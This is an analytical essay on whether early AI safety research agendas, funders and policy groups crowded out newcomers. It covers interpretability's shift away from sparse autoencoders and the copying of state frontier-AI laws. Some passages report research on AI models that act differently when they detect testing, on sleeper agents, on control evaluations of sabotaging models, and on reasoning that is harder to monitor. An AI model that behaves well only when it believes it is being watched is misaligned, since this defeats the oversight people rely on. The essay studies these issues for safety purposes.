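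Klepper could not count the people who would have started a car company sooner if they had not taken a good job at Ford. His figures show that incumbents train capable rivals, but not whether they train more rivals than they hold back.

There is similar evidence from AI safety itself. MATS reported in its announcement for summer 2026 that around 10 percent of its alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups. It had trained 446 fellows by then, so this is roughly 45 people. An ordinary employer probably produces founders at a lower rate, because MATS, unlike an employer, has no reason to keep its fellows. Many of the field's successful founders came from established groups, but that doesn't show how many would-be founders never left their jobs.

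Whether an established group gives newcomers more than it takes from them can depend on whether its staff leave. Suppose it hires 100 people, four of whom would otherwise have founded organizations immediately. After three years, those four leave to found them, as do five others who learned how on the job. Over ten years, newcomers lose three years of work from each of the first four, or 12 years, and gain seven from each of the other five, or 35. But if the four like their jobs too much to leave, newcomers lose 40 years of their work, more than the 35 they gain from the other five.

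For nonprofits, the training effect is probably larger. They are small, their pay gives staff less reason to stay, and they can replace most junior researchers from their many applicants. When a newcomer hires one of these researchers, it does the nonprofit little harm and gains someone with experience that is hard to get elsewhere.

If established groups do hold back better newcomers by keeping people, it is most likely to happen at frontier labs. The labs employ many of the senior researchers whom newcomers most need, and they can offer shares, computing power and colleagues that a new nonprofit can't match. But they can't simply forbid people to leave for a competitor, because California law stops employers there from enforcing most noncompete agreements.

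## Have early research agendas drawn effort away from better ones?

Researchers who change jobs usually take their research agenda with them, so one group's approach can shape the work of half a dozen others, including its competitors. A field can therefore have many independent employers and still neglect better ideas, because most of the employers are trying the same thing.

### How researchers pass an agenda on

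Many people enter technical AI safety through fellowships, where they work on projects that mentors have proposed. Fellows take the problem, the software and the standard for a good result from their mentor's agenda. Fellows who do well get jobs in the field, and some become mentors.

Kola Ayonrinde, an Anthropic fellow, did a project to improve the Jacobian lens, a tool Anthropic's researchers had built to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The original tool averaged measurements from many positions in a text, some of them very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that grouping the measurements and mostly ignoring the worst groups gave more reliable readings. The project started with a working tool, rival versions for comparison and a public website that could host a demonstration. A fellow with an unrelated idea would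 have lacked most of these advantages, which are the kind Arthur described in his work on increasing returns.

Calls for applicants may also draw researchers toward established agendas. Anthropic illustrates the topics it offers fellows with earlier papers, including its own *Sleeper Agents*, about hidden harmful behavior that persists in models through safety training. Reviewers may also favor established agendas if, as Chu and Evans suggest, they judge new work by its relation to papers they already know.

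In December 2026, Pranjal Garg, who had been applying for AI safety research posts mostly without success, set out to map what mentors in the field are passing on. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, he collected the projects and mentors' research streams that MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly, and labelled each with its themes. He regards each project as a bet by a senior researcher, so the full list shows where the field is directing its training effort. But counting projects gives a stream with one fellow the same weight as a stream with ten. It also can't show what applicants would have chosen to work on without a list.

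Small differences in how quickly trainees become mentors can decide which agenda grows faster. Suppose 10 mentors work on agenda A and 10 on agenda B, and each trains four people every two years. Results come quickly in A, and one trainee in four becomes a mentor by the next round. Results take longer in B, and only one in eight does. After six years A has 80 mentors and B has about 34, so A's share has grown from half to 70 percent, regardless of which agenda's research is more valuable. This calculation assumes that mentors never change their minds, though some of the most influential mentors in interpretability did.

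### Why interpretability attracted so many people

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Researchers can read all of these numbers but don't know what most of them mean. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to explain a model's behaviour from these internal parts, much as an engineer might work out what a circuit board does by tracing its connections.

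Interpretability appeals to AI safety researchers because a deceptive model might give perfect answers in every test. If researchers could see what the model was computing, they would not have to trust its answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that recent advances made it possible to hope that interpretability will succeed before models become overwhelmingly capable.

Interpretability was not one of the field's founding agendas. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 forum post, introduced the thinking of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, to readers more familiar with the ideas of Paul Christiano or MIRI's researchers. The post described his outlook as one that few people in the community had learned to adopt. Wiblin, who interviewed the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, described interpretability as having grown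 from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Interpretability therefore began as a later entrant and became an incumbent, and earlier agendas did not keep it out.

Interpretability research was also easy to join. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, noted that academics can improve interpretability methods without access to the largest models and can readily publish the results. A student with one graphics processor could analyze a small model and have a paper within months. That is a good reason for a student to choose the subject, but it is little evidence of how much the subject reduces the danger from AI.

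### What went wrong with sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers struggled to make sense of neurons, the individual units in a network, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to unpack these patterns. It converts a list of activations x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from the features:

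f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise |x − x̂|² + λΣf. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped each feature would then stand for one concept that a person could name.

After Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper that applied sparse autoencoders to a small language model, Nanda's team at DeepMind worked on them for much of 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues wrote that they had made "significant tactical errors" in this period. They had judged each autoencoder by how well it rebuilt activations with few features, and it was unclear what a good score meant.

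One such score measures how much of a model's performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 10 if researchers blank out a layer, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2), or 95 percent, of the lost performance. A new design might raise this to 96 percent. But nobody knew how high the score had to be for researchers to catch a deceptive model, or whether the missing 4 percent contained the information they needed.

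The team learned more when it applied the method to practical tasks. It had expected a classifier built on a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Researchers also got poor results when they tried to use the features to make a model forget something. In the team's tests, simple linear probes were better at detecting harmful prompts than more elaborate techniques. These probes check whether a model's activations point in a direction associated with, say, a harmful request. The autoencoders remained useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

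### The case for and against the work

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a network. It now starts from a safety problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it and uses the simplest method that works. Nanda had told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

The team's favourite example was Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a pattern of activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 percent of the time, which reading the model's answers would not have revealed.

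Critics can draw the opposite lesson from the same case. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given as the new approach was announced, pointed out that simple steering had worked better in that case than complex methods. If the most useful result needed only a simple technique, much of the effort spent on complex ones might have done more good elsewhere. Defenders can reply that people had to study activations for years before anyone knew that such a simple technique would work on a frontier model, and that the same people were then available to use it.

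Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in a comment on the DeepMind announcement that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". He blamed the approach's long dominance partly on the community's reverence for Olah. Hendrycks has his own research agenda to promote, but his objection predates the announcement, since he left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of research priorities, in 2021. His account resembles what Azoulay and colleagues found in the life sciences, where outsiders kept away from eminent people who had not tried to exclude them. But his account doesn't show how many researchers would have worked on something else, or what they would have achieved.

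Anthropic's team moved in the same direction a year after DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

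But Lindsey's reasons also support having trained interpretability researchers in the first place. Safety teams have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, methods that inspect activations directly become more useful. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its activations into readable text, and has found what it describes as a mental workspace whose contents don't appear in the model's output.

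Some of the effort that looked misdirected in 2025 had become useful by late 2026. Research on an approach can be worth doing in case the approach is needed later, even though it looks wasteful when judged before then. But the same argument could defend almost any neglected agenda, and most of those had far fewer people working on them.

### Does the change of direction show that nobody was locked in?

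If interpretability researchers were locked in to their original goal, it was only briefly. DeepMind's team announced its change of direction about two years after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, and Anthropic followed a year later. By comparison, neural networks were out of favour in AI for about 20 years. The interpretability researchers also changed course publicly and on their own initiative, while they still had jobs and money.

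The goals changed faster than the staff. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that interpretability researchers maximize their impact by looking for important problems that suit their skills. This is sensible advice for people who have spent years building those skills, but someone starting over with the same salary budget might have hired different people. The difficulty of switching subjects has probably kept the researchers closer to their old one than a fresh start would have.

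Researchers have also continued to work on some of the old methods. In June 2026, six months after the DeepMind announcement, Der, Kamath and Thompson described in *Circuits Updates* an Anthropic fellowship project on a new version of the sparse autoencoder. They still considered sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. They may be right, since Nanda and colleagues had not said that the method was worthless. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a method has survived because it works or because its users know how to use it.

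The new approach could crowd out other research in turn. Nanda and colleagues called on more researchers in companies and universities to join them, though they did not ask everyone to abandon ambitious work. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, warns that researchers who try both to improve a safety measure and to understand a model may end up counting only the first as progress. A method can reduce deception on a test without explaining why the model deceives, and a real discovery about how a model reasons may do no better than a simple baseline for now.

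Researchers may also have given up the ambitious version too soon. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata worked on the research that first made superposition popular, but he now thinks networks mostly don't use it. When he examined Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of its neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures. He also found that sparse autoencoders had mostly produced copies of existing neurons.

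If Cammarata is right, the early belief in superposition led researchers to build tools for unpacking it instead of studying the neurons directly, and complete understanding may be more feasible than DeepMind's team thinks. This would be a good example of researchers passing over a better approach for a more popular one within the same agenda. But Africa presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it.

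Richard Ngo, another commenter on the DeepMind announcement, complained more broadly that much of the field had stopped even trying to solve alignment and was looking for modest improvements that companies might accept. In his view, MIRI and Christiano had at least been aiming for fundamental scientific progress, and researchers who judge every project by its expected impact within ten years are unlikely to achieve it. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from small steps, and that many people think small steps can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

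Ngo and Hendrycks both think a popular way of working has displaced something better. But Hendrycks thinks researchers spent too long on an unrealistic project, while Ngo worries that they are giving up on ambitious science too easily. A funder trying to correct this mistake would therefore move in opposite directions depending on which of them they agreed with.

### What a funder's list of favourites can do

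A funder can influence research agendas before anyone writes a proposal. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to its call for technical AI safety proposals, described 21 research areas. The funder starred its favourites and put daggers on areas where it would set a high bar. It encouraged anyone considering several areas to avoid the daggered ones and ideally choose a starred one.

Four of the starred areas show what it was looking for:

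- Finding inputs that make a model break its developers' rules competently and in pursuit of a goal, rather than through a simple mistake.
- Control evaluations, in which one team plays the part of models trying to sabotage their developers and another team tries to get useful work out of those models or catch them.
- Building models with hidden bad behaviour on purpose, to see whether safety methods can find or remove it.
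- Alternatives to adversarial training, the usual practice of searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and training the model not to respond to them in that way.

The guide also specified methods. Proposals for research on making models forget dangerous information had to include a test against an attacker with full access to the model's internals, and the guide recommended a procedure from an existing paper. Several of its suggested projects extended earlier studies, for example by repeating a control evaluation by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood in a more realistic setting.

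Such detail can help newcomers. An applicant without contacts could learn exactly what the largest funder wanted, which usually requires talking to someone who works there. A shared test also gives an unknown researcher a way to beat a famous one. But the list disadvantages people whose ideas don't resemble anything on it, or who see a dagger next to their subject and don't apply.

Comparing the starred areas with later grants would not be enough to measure any effort the stars drew away from better research. Suppose 70 percent of the money went to starred areas, and 70 percent of the good proposals were also in those areas. The reviewers would not have favoured starred areas, but the stars may still have led researchers to write those proposals instead of others. Data on the grants could come from Manifund's Trace database, once somebody had sorted them into the 21 areas. Only the applicants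 could say what they would have proposed without the list.

### The topics that companies left to others

The topics favoured in the call look different when compared with what companies were publishing shortly before it. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint archive, and assigned each paper to the one topic that fitted it best.

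| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous information | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 | 1% |
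| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% |

The two largest topics account for 50 of the 80 papers. The concentration index is about 2,400, which is about what it would be if the companies had split their papers equally among four topics. But the index depends on how one draws the categories. The first row includes methods as different as collecting people's ratings and having two AI systems debate each other, and splitting that row would lower the index.

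Companies have commercial reasons for some of these choices. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies would want to improve it anyway. Delaney and colleagues considered how each topic might affect a company's reputation, legal obligations and the usefulness of its products. They concluded that companies' incentives to study deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, or safety by design were unlikely to grow much. Progress on these topics might be slow unless governments, charities or universities funded the work.

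Outside funders did move towards some of the gaps. The companies had published nothing on control and only one paper on deliberately misaligned models, and Open Philanthropy starred both kinds of work in its 2025 call. In 2026 it also backed work by Resolution that resembles safety by design. Funders who want to avoid duplicating what companies do should behave this way. The pattern also fits the resource-partitioning idea from organizational ecology, in which large generalists leave room for specialists.

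The counts stop in July 2024, and the companies have changed since. Anthropic now illustrates one of its fellowship topics with *Sleeper Agents*, a paper about deliberately misaligned models. For another topic, it cites papers on sabotage and on the safe use of untrusted models. So at least one company recruits people for an area that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. The published record also omits work that companies keep private, sometimes for good reasons, such as not helping attackers.

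### Did AI safety crowd out AI ethics?

Some critics think that AI safety as a whole has taken attention from AI ethics, the study of harms that people already suffer from AI, such as biased decisions about loans or policing. They argue that talk of future catastrophes lets companies and funders put off dealing with present injustice. Safety researchers, in turn, complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

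Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 had only safety terms, 2,959 had only ethics terms and 609 had both.

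They then linked people who had written a paper together, keeping only the 4,564 with at least two papers. Of these collaborations, 83.1 percent were between people in the same category. If the two groups were similar in size and people paired up at random, the figure would be about 50 percent. When the researchers shuffled the labels or rewired the links, they rarely found this much separation. After five steps from co-author to co-author, only 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random.

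The study also emphasizes how few people connect the groups. The 1 percent of authors with the most collaborators lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But shuffling the safety and ethics labels only lowered this figure to 52.9 percent, so most of the dependence on a few people comes from the structure of the whole network rather than a division between safety and ethics.

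Separation between safety and ethics also doesn't show that one crowded out the other. People mostly write papers with colleagues who share their training and interests, and the study doesn't compare this separation with that between other neighbouring subjects, such as computer vision and robotics. More than half of the authors in the network had used terms from both lists, so many at least knew the other side's vocabulary.

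Safety and ethics research had almost the same number of papers, whereas we would expect far fewer ethics papers if safety research had drawn much of the effort away from ethics. The comparison probably overstates ethics research's share, though. Two of the conferences specialize in ethics and together supplied nearly 1,500 of the papers in the initial collection, while a conference on secure and trustworthy AI supplied 130. The study also left out forums, company websites and preprint archives, where much AI safety work appears. It didn't measure funding or political attention, the main things critics say ethics has lost.

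### What would show that a neglected agenda was better?

A field can gain by moving people from a popular agenda to a neglected one, even if the neglected one is no better, as long as the next person to move achieves more there than they would have by staying. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 90 on agenda A and 10 on agenda B, and that each agenda's output grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, because the first few take the best problems.

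| Output of a team in B, compared with an equally large team in A | Best split between A and B | Output lost with 90 in A and 10 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 80 and 20 | 1% |
| The same | 50 and 50 | 11% |
| Twice as much | 20 and 80 | 29% |

The same lopsided split between agendas may be almost ideal or may waste more than a quarter of what the field could produce. If the agendas are equally good, the field loses 11 percent of that output. So even an accurate count of projects or papers can't show that an agenda is too popular without some estimate of what people produce in each one.

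Researchers can estimate whether one approach has drawn effort away from a better one when both attempt the same task. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes were both used to recognize harmful prompts, and linear probes, the older and simpler method, did better. This is the clearest evidence so far that a popular approach in AI safety had been taking effort from a better one, at least for that task. The evidence exists because a team that had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders was willing to publish the result.

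Nobody has run a comparable test between whole agendas, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Control researchers assume a model may be hostile and try to limit what it can do, while interpretability researchers try to find out whether it is hostile. MIRI's former programme aimed at systems that did not exist yet, so no experiment on current models could have settled whether it deserved more people. Even in Alzheimer's research, where drug trials provide a common test, no rival to the amyloid theory has yet done clearly better.

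Control is the closest example of a neglected agenda that turned out to be valuable. Companies had published no papers on it by mid-2024, but the largest funder starred it in its 2025 list, and Anthropic now recruits fellows to work on it. This shows how quickly a promising idea can gain support in AI safety, though interpretability gained support quickly too.

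## Do the first policy groups fix what later ones can propose?

Early choices could last longer in AI policy than in research, and limit what later groups can realistically propose. This is because the interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic could drop their original goal by deciding to, while an adviser who no longer supports a law needs a new majority to change it.

### Why early rules tend to stay

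Lawmakers copy each other because wording that has already got past a legislature, company lawyers and a governor is quicker and safer to use than new wording. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, three months after California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The two have nearly identical text, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), although New York strengthened some parts. For example, its maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, while California's is $1 million. Once a company has built its procedures around one state's definitions, it also has reason to want other states to use them.

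Governments also tend to consult the same people. Yoshua Bengio supported an early California bill, then chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another of the code's groups and co-wrote a report on AI policy for California's governor. Many of the same companies and civil society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and some of those groups shared philanthropic funders. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS that compares nine sets of rules and proposals for the most capable models, attributes the similarity between American and European rules to this overlap. Someone with a different idea therefore has to win over people who already broadly agree with each other.

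Legislatures rarely repeal what they have passed. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, writes in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* that Congress has historically averaged less than one full repeal per two-year session. But amendments are much more common. The EU adopted its AI Act in mid-2024, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) already lists a regulation amending it.

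### How a company's promise became law

Two early ideas have spread furthest. One is the safety framework, in which a developer names dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and commits to safeguards if it does. For example, one ability Anthropic names is significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says METR introduced the concept of these policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025.

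SB 53 then required the largest developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe how they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold for catastrophic risk. The EU's code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires thresholds too. This idea from a small nonprofit went from a voluntary policy to law in about two years.

Some of its early supporters had hoped for this. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he wanted governments to treat companies' policies as a "floor" for regulation if political will proved strong. If it proved weak, the voluntary policies might be the best anyone could get.

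Lawmakers adopted the form of the frameworks but left much of the content to the companies. In December 2025, eight of the 12 policies included conditions for halting a model's development. American state laws don't require these conditions, so companies can change them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its main reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic also said the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since declaring it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

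The first framework's strictest terms therefore weren't permanent, even at the company that wrote them. Later groups can persuade a company to adopt a better safeguard without waiting for a new law, but the company can remove it just as easily.

### What happened to the stricter proposals?

A framework law could do harm by satisfying politicians who would otherwise have passed something stronger. Four stronger proposals had serious supporters.

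| Proposal | Early supporters | Position by mid-2026 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to be able to shut a model down completely | California's SB 1047 | Missing from the later state bills | Unpopular |
| A ban on releasing models that pose too much risk | An earlier version of RAISE | Removed before it became law | Possibly displaced |
| Compulsory outside audits | Drafts of SB 53 and RAISE | Removed from both, then approved in Illinois | Delayed |
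| A licence for the most powerful models | OpenAI in 2023, the Center for AI Policy | No law | Unpopular |

SB 1047 is the best evidence that stricter rules could fail even when no milder law blocked them. The bill required a safety framework, and it also included shutdown powers and duties for companies that rent out computing power. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry, a year before he signed SB 53. European negotiators had never seriously considered compulsory shutdown powers.

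New York's release ban is the strongest candidate for a proposal that was displaced. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", because RAISE and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it. The New York legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, but the governor signed it only after California had settled on requiring disclosure. However, largely the same companies lobbied in both states, so New York might have dropped the ban even without SB 53.

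Legislation on audits shows that the template could be extended. SB 53 made outside evaluations optional, but Illinois later approved a bill that requires them. Virginia and Connecticut have passed laws for independent organizations that verify AI systems.

Licensing came closest to a revival in spring 2026. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and the White House briefly considered requiring a review before companies released such models. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary. CSIS describes this as a limited departure from the administration's opposition to regulation, and that opposition explains the outcome better than anything an early policy group did.

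A federal law could be a much firmer barrier to later proposals. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill released the same week would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. Illinois could require audits because it was free to depart from California's approach. If Congress removes that freedom, a later group with a better proposal will have to persuade Congress.

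Early policy groups have not prevented others from drafting new alternatives, though drafting a bill is much easier than passing one. The bills listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) include one for independent evaluation of frontier models and another for monitoring AI systems that improve themselves.

### The threshold that outlived its order

The other early idea was to decide which models to regulate by how much computation developers used to train them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 and RAISE both use the same threshold. CSIS found that it was also a benchmark for negotiators of the EU's AI Act, who chose 10²⁵ for their strictest tier.

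Training computation is easy to define and developers know it in advance, but it is an imperfect measure of danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, below both thresholds. The most advanced models might still be covered because companies keep using more computation, but older dangerous abilities would become available in models the rules don't cover. Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047.

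Several alternatives were available:

- Regulators could name particular models. The European AI Office can do this for a model below its threshold. A draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose adding smaller developers, but only the legislature could have approved the change, and legislators later dropped the idea.
- The rules could depend on money. SB 53 covers only developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million as well as a model above 10²⁶ operations. A Michigan bill uses the cost of computation instead.
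- The rules could single out models that learn from the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation. New York considered this after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, then dropped it. Another technique might have produced equally capable small models that escaped the rule.

The threshold did not displace most of these ideas. Europe combined it with the power to designate models, and California combined it with a revenue test. The distillation rule had a separate flaw.

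The choice of threshold still matters. Epoch AI's estimates put three models above 10²⁶ operations and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ by May 2026, so Europe's strictest tier covered roughly six times as many models as the American threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* states that no current model reaches the American threshold, which conflicts with Epoch's estimates.

California's SB 53 allows for the number to be corrected. It requires an annual review of its definitions, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and recommends that future laws also consider factors other than computation. But one purpose of the review is to match federal or international usage, which could spread a better definition quickly or make a poor one harder to replace.

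### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Early AI safety groups also influenced which dangers politicians heard about. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. Critics who think AI safety has crowded out AI ethics make the same complaint.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. Talk of extinction might, for example, increase investment in AI or make company leaders more prominent. A critic has to show that this happened, that the talk caused it, and that it reduced efforts against present harms. The evidence that the talk caused it is often weak, since ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the talk.

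In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk from AI changes what the public worries about. They recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024, and nobody took part in more than one. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

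The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much each would matter.

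The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12-point increase could easily be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

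One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which was probably noise. People in every group of that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

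This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but it can't show what years of coverage would do. Participants can also rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a committee that holds a hearing on one has less time for the other. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, estimated that the average congressional staffer may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this and related research, notes that the experiments don't settle questions about funding and regulators' attention.

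The evidence from the laws is mixed. According to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, American frontier laws concentrate on disasters that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU's code also covers harmful manipulation. A state that copies California's definitions therefore copies a narrow list of harms. But states have introduced hundreds of other AI bills, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm to children. Officials have not abandoned present harms, though nobody knows how much more they would have done if they had heard less about extinction. Researchers who focus on extinction rarely write papers with those who focus on present harms, but that is weak evidence about who gets politicians' time.

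### The advocacy group that ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy tried to get Congress to pass much stronger laws than SB 53. Its model bill proposed licences, independent audits and emergency powers for the government. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers, endorsed about a dozen bills and persuaded three offices to change draft legislation. It closed in mid-2025 for lack of funding.

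Green-Lowe had warned in a final appeal that closing would damage the group's relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. His former employee blamed the group's own mistakes for the money running out. It had hired too quickly, some staff were unsuited to their roles, and two members of the founding team left early amid disagreements about strategy. The employee gave these mistakes more weight after hearing from people familiar with funders' decisions.

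The writer also believed that funders set too high a bar for advocacy, partly because they feared that one advocacy group could crowd out a better one. If a staffer agrees to only one meeting about AI safety, for example, that meeting may go to a clumsy group instead of a better one. In this case, the fear of crowding out may have helped keep a newcomer from surviving.

The writer doubted that meetings compete so directly. Representative Bill Foster spoke at an event where the center demonstrated the dangers of AI, and later attended other groups' AI safety events. This is one case, and he may already have been interested. But a staffer who becomes curious at a first meeting may make time for a second. Similarly, early organizations in a new field can make later ones easier to found.

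Green-Lowe blamed the funders' backgrounds. He used professional profiles to classify the AI safety grantmaking staff of Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found one person with clear experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with minor experience. Counting each borderline case as half an expert and each person with minor experience as 15 percent of one, he got the equivalent of five advocacy experts. By similar rules he counted 19 researchers, almost four for every advocacy expert. He also estimated that the field employed three governance researchers for every advocate, and he thought the two ratios were connected.

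The census shows that few grantmakers had worked in politics, but the exact ratio depends on his weights. He counted recent graduates as researchers and could not assess anonymous advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The census also is not evidence of bias, because funders with good reasons to prefer research would hire researchers to assess it. Several of these funders had turned down his organization, so he was not a neutral judge, although he shared a draft with all five and corrected the errors they pointed out.

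### Why funders held back

Open Philanthropy had explained its caution years earlier, in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020. It said it often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would help or do harm. For example, stricter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might shift development to countries with lower standards.

It illustrated the problem with two grants of $1 million. The first has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. The second has the same chance of success but also a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, so it is worth only 20. If the chance of harm rose to 40 percent, the grant would be worth nothing on average. Failed research usually only wastes money, so this reasoning favours funding research, at least until funders know which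 policies they want.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some advocacy and had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another Washington group. It told Green-Lowe that it appreciated his organization's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and that several other advocacy groups were doing good work with too few donors to support them all. Longview also said it had better opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. If the two funders were right, the center lost to stronger competitors, which is how a field should work. Green-Lowe objected that neither gave him scores or clear standards, so he could not check their judgment.

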